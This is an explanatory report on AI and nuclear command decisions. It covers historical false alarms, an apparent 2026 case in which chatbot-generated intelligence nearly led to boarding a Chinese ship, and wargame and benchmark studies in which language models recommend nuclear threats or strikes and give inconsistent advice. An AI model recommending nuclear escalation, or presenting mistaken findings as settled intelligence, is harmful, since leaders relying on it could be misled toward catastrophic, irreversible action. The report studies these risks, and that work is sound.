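The effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Tao suggests that people might take more care when millions of lives are at stake, but that stress, complicated data and years of good performance by the system could make them defer to it more.

### Senior nuclear decision-makers

No public experiment seems to have tested whether presidents, their military advisers or the officers who assess missile warnings would follow an AI that is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public partly by arguing that the people who identify aircraft are fairly junior personnel, not leaders in the White House. By the same reasoning, their results are a poor guide to how a president would behave.

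The existing work is mostly opinion and theory. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) summarises a discussion among officials and specialists. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions and making uncertain situations seem certain. It draws on theories of decision-making and on reports of AI targeting in Gaza and Ukraine, where commanders face different choices from those of a president who has received a missile warning. An experiment with British members of Parliament tested whether automating nuclear weapons makes a threat more believable, but not whether the members would follow a machine's advice.

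A president might never see the AI's output. Like the captain of the *Vincennes*, the president would probably hear a summary from trusted officers who had already interpreted the data. Testing the president's judgement alone would therefore miss errors that those officers introduced or failed to catch. A more useful experiment would put serving or retired warning officers and advisers through a complete exercise, after months in which the system had worked well. It would include attacks that the system missed as well as false alarms, and some participants would get the same advice from a person instead of the AI. Governments could add such tests to the command exercises they already run, but they would probably keep the results secret.

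## What do past false alarms show about human judgement?

Warning officers have already faced an unplanned version of that test, when their screens showed an attack and nobody yet knew it was false. Officials have taken reassurance from these episodes, arguing that human doubt is a safeguard no machine supplies. The strength of that argument depends on what exposed the error each time, which declassified documents describe in detail for the American alarms of 1979 and 1980.

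### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later explained in writing to President Jimmy Carter that a simulated attack, meant for a test, had entered the live warning display, according to a White House note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they alerted the other command posts. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

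NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within a minute because they received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, so nobody convened the missile attack conference, which would have included President Carter.

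Newspapers blamed the NORAD false alarm on someone loading the wrong training tape, and many people still do. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing software on the same computers that handled real warnings, and a simulated attack somehow appeared on the regular display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get one for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test centre that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

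Later accounts also contradict Brown's statement to Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, describes a full alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event, in a top-secret memo, about facts that Carter could check. Bomber crews did start their engines during the alarms of June 1980, so later writers may have confused the two events.

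### The faulty chip of June 1980

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the next alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, a SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because standing instructions required this after any indication of an attack. The display cleared but soon showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

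All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the reports did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts.

A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages caused the false alarm. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's officers had no display of what their system was sending. On 6 June, engineers trying to find the fault ran the system in the same configuration and set off a second false alarm. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews started their engines again.

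The best-known story from these years appears in a memoir by Robert Gates, then on the White House staff. Odom wakes his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to say 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom calls a third time to say that the other warning systems show nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, while Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980. June looks more likely because that alarm came in the middle of the night, Odom later wrote that he had monitored the conference call, and 2,200 is the sort of number that a chip turning zeros into 2s would produce. But that fault would not explain the 250, and Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him.

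### Seven calls a day

The officers who dismissed these alarms had plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted every conference call in the warning system over 18 months.

| Type of call | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
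| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven calls a day. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The last row of the table matters most for judging the safeguard because it shows that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. These alarms had therefore tested duty officers and generals but never a president.

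Sensors can also mislead when they are working properly and the missiles are real. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes Soviet test launches in March 1980. The area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, once officers had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

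### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensor. The sun, the base and the satellite lined up near the autumn equinox in a way that made this possible. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it would fit with the Soviet Union beginning to use a satellite with a different view of the same bases the next year.

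Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and later gave reasons for a judgement that is often called a gut feeling. He expected a real American attack to involve many missiles, and thought that nobody would start a war with five. Physics Today adds that he doubted the satellites, and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Chatham House also attributes his intuition to experience of unreliable Soviet warning systems. All these explanations depend on what Petrov said afterwards, when he knew he had been right.

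Popular accounts overstate Stanislav Petrov's power. History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* says his superiors would "almost certainly have ordered a retaliatory strike" if he had confirmed the attack, because Soviet policy was to launch on warning. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says more cautiously that his decision "may have" prevented a nuclear war.

Petrov could neither order a launch nor veto one. The computer passed such an alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff. Soviet forces planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not on a satellite warning alone. If everyone had believed the alarm, the next step would probably have been a preliminary command that readied the system to pass on a launch order. However, Forden and colleagues found it unclear what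 launch arrangements applied that night, and Petrov could not have known what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning in such a tense autumn. He judged the alarm correctly under pressure, but he was one of several barriers to a launch.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

Less is public about the Russian alarm of January 1995, when a research rocket launched from Norway looked on radar like the start of an American attack. According to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his nuclear command system. Activating the system lets a president receive information and give orders. It does not show what Yeltsin was inclined to order, though writers often take it to mean that Russia nearly launched. If his report is accurate, this is the only one of these alarms known to have reached a head of state.

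### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

A more recent error began with a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report had claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the finding look like conventional analysis.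 Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. Boarding a ship is also a much less drastic act than a nuclear launch. Still, if the sources are right, an AI's mistake could reach a nuclear briefing by the same path. Under a rule like Shanahan's, that analysts must declare their use of generative AI, readers would at least have known to check the finding.

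Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that all this happened under direct human supervision. People asked the question, approved the answer, read the report and planned the operation. Officials stopped the operation by going back to the original intelligence, though Schuler does not explain what made them look. They may have had doubts, or they may have been doing a routine check before a boarding.

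### The argument from human doubt

Brown drew the official lesson in 1979, praising "a system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater agreed, writing that the electronic part of the system had produced false information in June 1980 but "the human part correctly evaluated it". In another memo to Carter that year, quoted in Time, Brown said there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. The same reasoning now supports keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions, since people rejected the machines' false alarms and a system without people would have had nothing to stop it from acting on them.

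In 1979 and 1980 officers rejected NORAD's data mainly because satellites and radars did not support it, so some of the credit belongs to the sensors. A program could make that comparison too. After June 1980 NORAD added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and SAC told its duty officer that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. SAC's instruction replaced some of the officer's individual judgement with a rule.

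A rule can catch only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Nobody had written a rule for 2s appearing at random in a line-checking message, but the officers could see that the numbers made no sense as an attack. This is the best evidence in these cases that people contribute something automated rules do not. Hart and Goldwater were less sure that human judgement would always help. They described "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data.

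People also helped cause the alarms they caught. They tested software on the live system, designed a line check that looked like an attack warning and, in the Soviet Union, rushed satellites into service. GAO traced the failures of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and missing software checks. People can still be a useful safeguard, but these incidents were not simply cases of people correcting machines' mistakes.

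### Only the alarms that ended well

The known false alarms are a biased sample. If a government had believed a false alarm and launched nuclear weapons, few people might have been left to study it, so the recorded cases would look reassuring even if people were poor judges.

The list would be weak evidence even without that bias. People rejected five serious false alarms in time: one in 1979, two in June 1980, one in 1983 and one in 1995. If they wrongly accepted 45 per cent of such alarms, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting five in a row right, so by the usual statistical standard five successes cannot rule out an error rate that high. The true rate is probably much lower, because several people and sensors usually have to fail together, but that supports confidence in the whole system more than in anyone's intuition.

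The bias is weaker for mistakes lower down the chain, because people survive them and can record them. The documents show people at those levels acting on false alarms quite often. Bomber crews started their engines twice in four days. On 3 June the Pacific command's airborne post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. In 2026 the response to a false report reached the stage of a boarding party. Each time somebody was able to reverse the decision because the first steps could be undone.

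Even reversible steps carry some risk if an enemy can see them. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. A defence official could only reply, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or with Soviet missile tests. The second possibility was plausible, since the Soviet test launches that worried NORAD in March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed.

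Officials also disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, but the GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements could be true if the premature reaction would have been bombers taking off rather than missiles being launched.

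All these alarms were false, so a device that rejected every warning would also have a perfect record. We can't tell from these cases whether officers can distinguish real attacks from false alarms, because there haven't been any real attacks. In calm times disbelief is nearly always correct, as Bayes' rule implies. The history therefore supports doubting warnings in peacetime, but it provides little evidence of how well people would judge a warning in a severe crisis, when doubt could be the mistake.

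### What Petrov's successor might lack

Petrov's judgement deserves study even if he did not save the world alone, because his reasons depended on circumstances that automation could remove.

Petrov expected an American attack to be huge, so the five launches the computer reported looked wrong to him. Software that merged the satellite data with everything else and displayed only a 90 per cent probability of attack would have hidden the small number of launches from him. The officers of June 1980 likewise needed to see that different screens showed different numbers. But background knowledge can be wrong. An attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy command centres, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would then dismiss a real attack.

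He also had good reasons to distrust the warning, since the satellites were new and people knew that Soviet warning systems were unreliable. Engineers have since improved the Russian system, partly because of his alarm. That should mean fewer false warnings, but a successor who has seen the system work for years has less reason to question any that still occur, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. The analyst's readers in 2026 had even less reason for doubt, because the report looked like any other.

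Having time also helped him. Soviet radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30. Waiting for the radars to confirm a launch meant giving up those extra minutes, so an officer with orders to save them might not wait.

Finally, Petrov, unlike a program, had a personal stake in the decision. Dismissing a real attack could leave his country less prepared for it, and confirming a false one might help to start a war. But a personal stake encourages careful judgement only if the person deciding would suffer from either mistake. Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for the false alarm to avoid admitting the system's flaws. An officer who sees a colleague treated like that may conclude that it is safer to agree with the computer.

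A government can also allow for false warnings in its plans, so that less depends on the officer on duty. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019). In 1983, the Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating gave similar protection, which would have held even if Petrov had believed his screen.

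## How do AI models answer when asked about using nuclear weapons?

The computer in Petrov's bunker reported missile launches but did not recommend a response, whereas an LLM can do both. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and nobody seriously proposes to let an LLM launch them. But a model could draft the assessments and options that leaders see. A staff officer might give one the latest reports of Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. If the draft includes a nuclear threat and the officer leaves it in, the threat becomes one of the leader's options. The officer may accept the draft too readily, as people often do with automated advice.

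Researchers have studied what models recommend by giving them imaginary crises. Because people disagree about the right answers, these studies mostly measure how often a model chooses force and whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

### Early wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first finding on this question to draw attention. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 imaginary days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. This hints that such training encourages restraint, though one model is weak evidence.

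That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and had three models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine, respectively. The models also played much the same way whether the researchers described the team members as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", so they were poor at simulating particular people.

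### 380,000 answers about nuclear policy

The largest study so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model, acting as an adviser, must pick one of five responses: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

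The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. The models refused only six times.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
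| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

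In the escalation scenarios, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of a model's answers, and nearly all of these were threats. A threat is much less drastic than a launch, but it can lead the other side to put its own forces on alert. Jensen and colleagues worry that software which suggests nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal.

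The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 per cent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations (78 per cent) came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so an officer who asked it only once could easily have received a nuclear recommendation by chance.

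Gemini avoided escalation in a crisis more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate in 69 per cent of its answers about arms control.

### The country and the wording

The models recommended nuclear options much more often to some countries than to others. Averaged over all eight models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. The differences may reflect prejudice absorbed from the training data, or they may be sound advice. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack by a stronger army. Jensen and colleagues rightly decline to call the differences bias, because that would require a neutral standard.

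The differences could matter even to an American president, who might want a model to predict what North Korea will do rather than advise on what it should do. If models also overestimate how often North Korea would use nuclear weapons, they could make a false alarm look more credible. The benchmark did not test predictions, so this is only a possibility.

Alarming language had less effect. In one version of each scenario, the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

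### Models as opposing leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) placed models in simulated crises where, as in a real one, the opponent responds. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

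On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne scored each action, from complete surrender (−95) to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities (1,000), with all-out conventional war at 100 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

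| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 on the scale, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a limited strike (450). A game with such a threat but no strike would still count towards it.

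Three games ended in a full strategic attack, but only one of the attacks was deliberate. Payne had added a rule that gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one up to three steps higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one game and multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) in another, and the rule raised both to a full strategic attack (1,000). GPT-5.2 is still partly responsible, since it had already chosen to use several nuclear weapons in one of those games. Gemini chose its attack deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game in which each side feared that the other would strike first.

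GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak score rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained may become aggressive under time pressure. That is plausible, but the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. In one, players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

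The scoring also helps explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, so a concession would usually lose territory and bring nothing in return. Nuclear threats and strikes did not work well as pressure, since the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Human leaders might respond differently, but this result is a reason to question a model that recommends nuclear threats to make an enemy back down.

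### The same decision in Japanese

Even the language of a prompt can change a model's recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, described as an academic game in the prompt. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none and cannot retaliate. Alpha's leaders expect to win, and the prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese.

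When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it recommended one in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, the language made little difference (97 and 90 per cent). Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended fewer launches in Japanese when Alpha was ahead. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

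Claude had translated the prompts, so the Japanese version might have differed in tone. To check, Touchent used the English prompt in which Alpha was ahead and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, so the language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the translation. But the rate for the same prompt had been 40 per cent without any such instruction. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English, the language of the prompt, therefore changed its advice almost as much as changing the instruction from English to Japanese did.

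Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings has linked nuclear weapons more strongly with human suffering in that language. Claude Sonnet did use moral terms more often in Japanese. In the English runs with Alpha ahead, it recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning included such terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. However, the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data, so Touchent's explanation remains a guess.

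### From games to real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these nuclear studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 0.01 per cent of its escalation answers in the benchmark, but in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game. In Payne's games, it always reached 450 with a deadline but rarely without one. Its willingness to recommend a nuclear strike depends too heavily on the task to be described by a single number.

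Games encourage bold moves. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move, with no downside, so a model that launched was following the rules. People can also be reckless in games, as some of Tao's participants were. A model that treats an exercise as a game might be more careful with a real briefing, but researchers cannot test that without a real crisis.

Models can sound much more cautious in other exercises. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four non-nuclear simulations, including a dispute over Greenland. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. They made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, depending on the model, and in 16 to 33 per cent of second-round decisions. Their choices also became more severe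 in the second round, despite the cooperative language.

Another limitation is that the models had to choose from fixed options, while a real adviser can propose a private message, a delay or a conditional offer. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" added to the choices. The models chose it in 19 per cent of answers to escalation prompts and 39 per cent of answers to the other prompts. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation, so the original figures probably understated the models' willingness to cooperate. The distortion was probably smaller in the escalation scenarios.

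Language models also give inconsistent advice when their answers are free-form. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five older models to advise a president in their own words during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. They used software that scores differences in meaning to compare 20 answers at a time. All five models gave substantially different advice from one run to the next.

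The benchmark's rates are hard to judge because its questions have no agreed right answers. A nuclear threat might be reasonable for a country that has just lost half its arsenal. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so it is unclear whether experts would recommend threats more or less often than the models. GLM recommends them nearly three times as often as ERNIE, but the study cannot show which model gives better advice.

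Careful instructions can make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of Rivera's wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, reduced the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The experiment shows that a model's aggression can be changed, but the score doesn't measure whether restraint is wise, so a model that always gave in would do very well. The de-escalation instructions added fewer than 50 words, and a similarly small change might also make a model more warlike.

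All these results also come from particular versions of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may answer differently. A government would probably add its own instructions and classified documents, so it would need to test the complete system its staff would use.

### What inconsistency means for trust

Inconsistency limits how reliable a model can be, even when nobody knows the right answers. In the benchmark, all five answers agreed on 43 per cent of escalation prompts, exactly four agreed on another 24 per cent, and at most three agreed on the remaining 33 per cent. Suppose that each prompt has one right answer and, to be generous, that the models' most common answer is always right. The share of right answers is then at most:

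(0.43 × 1) + (0.24 × 0.8) + (0.33 × 0.6) ≈ 0.82

At least 18 per cent of the answers would therefore be wrong, and the true figure could be far higher. The calculation does not apply where two options are equally good, as a conventional threat and a conventional strike might sometimes be. But if avoiding escalation and threatening nuclear war are equally good, the leader needs to know that, and a single answer does not show it.

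A staff could make the answers more uniform by setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that, even at zero temperature, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random variation did. An officer who asked the question only one way would see a stable answer and might mistake it for a well-founded one.

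The order of the options can matter too. In the benchmark's arms-control questions, which had two options, Llama chose the second 65 per cent of the time. This implies that order determined about 30 per cent of its answers, if it had no effect on the rest. Jensen and colleagues do not consider these effects a major concern, and because they shuffled the options, order should largely cancel out in their averages. But an officer who enters a list only once could get an answer that depends on the order of the options.

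Inconsistent advice is also easy to exploit. Someone who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommends one, then put only that answer in the briefing. This would be harder if staff had to ask each question several times, varying the wording and order, and report every answer. Leaders would also see when the model gives no consistent answer, for example if three runs recommend a conventional threat and two a nuclear one.

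Agreement between runs is weak evidence that the advice is good. Gemini was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 English runs, even when Alpha was already winning. Repeated answers from one model come from the same training and share its flaws, so five matching answers should count as one opinion.

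## What sets nuclear decisions apart morally?

Judging a model's nuclear advice requires a view of what a leader ought to do. Everyday moral habits are a poor guide to this, because people formed them while making decisions with smaller and more familiar consequences.

### Why familiar rules fit badly

The number of possible deaths can make people question moral rules they otherwise treat as fixed. Someone who would never kill one innocent person to save five may be less sure if the killing would save five million. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, assumed that when an act would prevent enormous harm and serious injustice, its expected consequences override other moral considerations. Kavka thought that even philosophers who normally forbid certain acts, such as Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, allowed exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. With nuclear weapons, however, breaking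 a moral rule to prevent a catastrophe may cause one.

Many victims of a nuclear war would have no part in the dispute. In an October 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin list climatic changes, ruined agriculture, mass displacement and starvation among the long-term effects. Kavka's 1978 example of retaliation included a chance that fallout would destroy the human race, and a later version in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* adds ash and dust that block the sun. Such effects would harm people in neutral countries, who have threatened nobody, and people not yet born, who cannot be consulted. If extinction is possible, the loss includes all future generations, so a leader who compares only the two sides' casualties may leave out most of what is at stake.

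A launch also can't be undone, whereas a leader who waits can usually still launch later. If the alarm is false, a leader who waits has lost nothing. If it is real, the leader can still order submarines to fire, unless the attack has killed or cut off everyone with the authority to give the order. Better evidence would also arrive within half an hour, when the presence or absence of explosions would show whether the sensors were right. A state that waits may lose its silo missiles, but these are only one of several means of retaliating.

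Lack of time normally excuses mistakes. We blame a driver who swerves the wrong way less than one who had an hour to choose a route and chose badly. But a government that plans to launch on warning has partly created its own emergency. It has had decades to plan for an uncertain alarm, so it can't excuse a bad plan by pointing out that the president has only six minutes to decide.

Finally, nobody can learn to make these decisions by trial and error. Surgeons and airlines have made their work safer by studying deaths, but the first mistaken nuclear launch might leave little chance to apply the lesson. A common reason for accepting a gamble with good odds is that wins and losses average out over many gambles, as they do for an insurer that recovers from a bad year. That reason is weaker here because a country may not survive a single nuclear war.

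### Discrimination and proportionality

The oldest limits on killing in war come from just war theory, which has two rules about how to fight. Discrimination means attacking only military targets and never civilians as such. Proportionality means that the harm an attack on a military target does to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. The law of armed conflict contains both rules. In *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a collection of essays by people who have worked on deterrence, editor Brad Roberts writes that military personnel who operate nuclear forces must ensure that their actions would comply with that law.

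A retaliatory strike on a city to punish its government breaks the rule of discrimination. A strike on a remote missile silo might satisfy that rule but still be disproportionate, because fallout drifts and the attacker may already have fired the silo's missiles, leaving less military gain to justify civilian deaths.

The philosopher David Lewis expressed some sympathy in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) with people who want to avenge their country. But he thought that nuclear vengeance on the Soviet Union would mostly kill people who obeyed their government out of fear and were its victims too. He noticed the awkward consequence that citizens of a democracy would be a fairer target, because they accept some responsibility for what their government does. He added that an attack on a democracy would still kill infants, who have no such responsibility.

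A false alarm makes the moral position worse because the leader, believing they are retaliating, launches a first strike on a country that has not attacked. An honest mistake may reduce the leader's blame, but the victims have no less reason to complain.

Some critics object to threatening a nuclear launch as well as to carrying one out. Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in Roberts's collection that deterrence holds the adversary's entire population hostage and accepts a similar risk at home. He thinks deterrence prevented a nuclear war between the superpowers, but doubts that effectiveness alone makes a policy moral when a mistaken decision, a communication failure or an accident could kill whole populations.

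### How certain must a leader be?

Rudner's principle, that people need stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse, has an exact form when a leader must choose between launching and waiting. Let p be the chance that the attack is real. Let F be the loss from launching on a false alarm, and W the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. Launching is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Waiting is a mistake only if the attack is real, so its expected loss is p × W. Launching has the lower expected loss if:

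p × W > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + W) > F, and therefore, as long as F + W is positive:

p > F ÷ (F + W)

The threshold depends only on how many times larger F is than W.

| Loss from a mistaken launch (F) | Chance of a real attack needed to justify launching |
|---|---|
| Equal to W | More than 50% |
| 9 times W | More than 90% |
| 99 times W | More than 99% |
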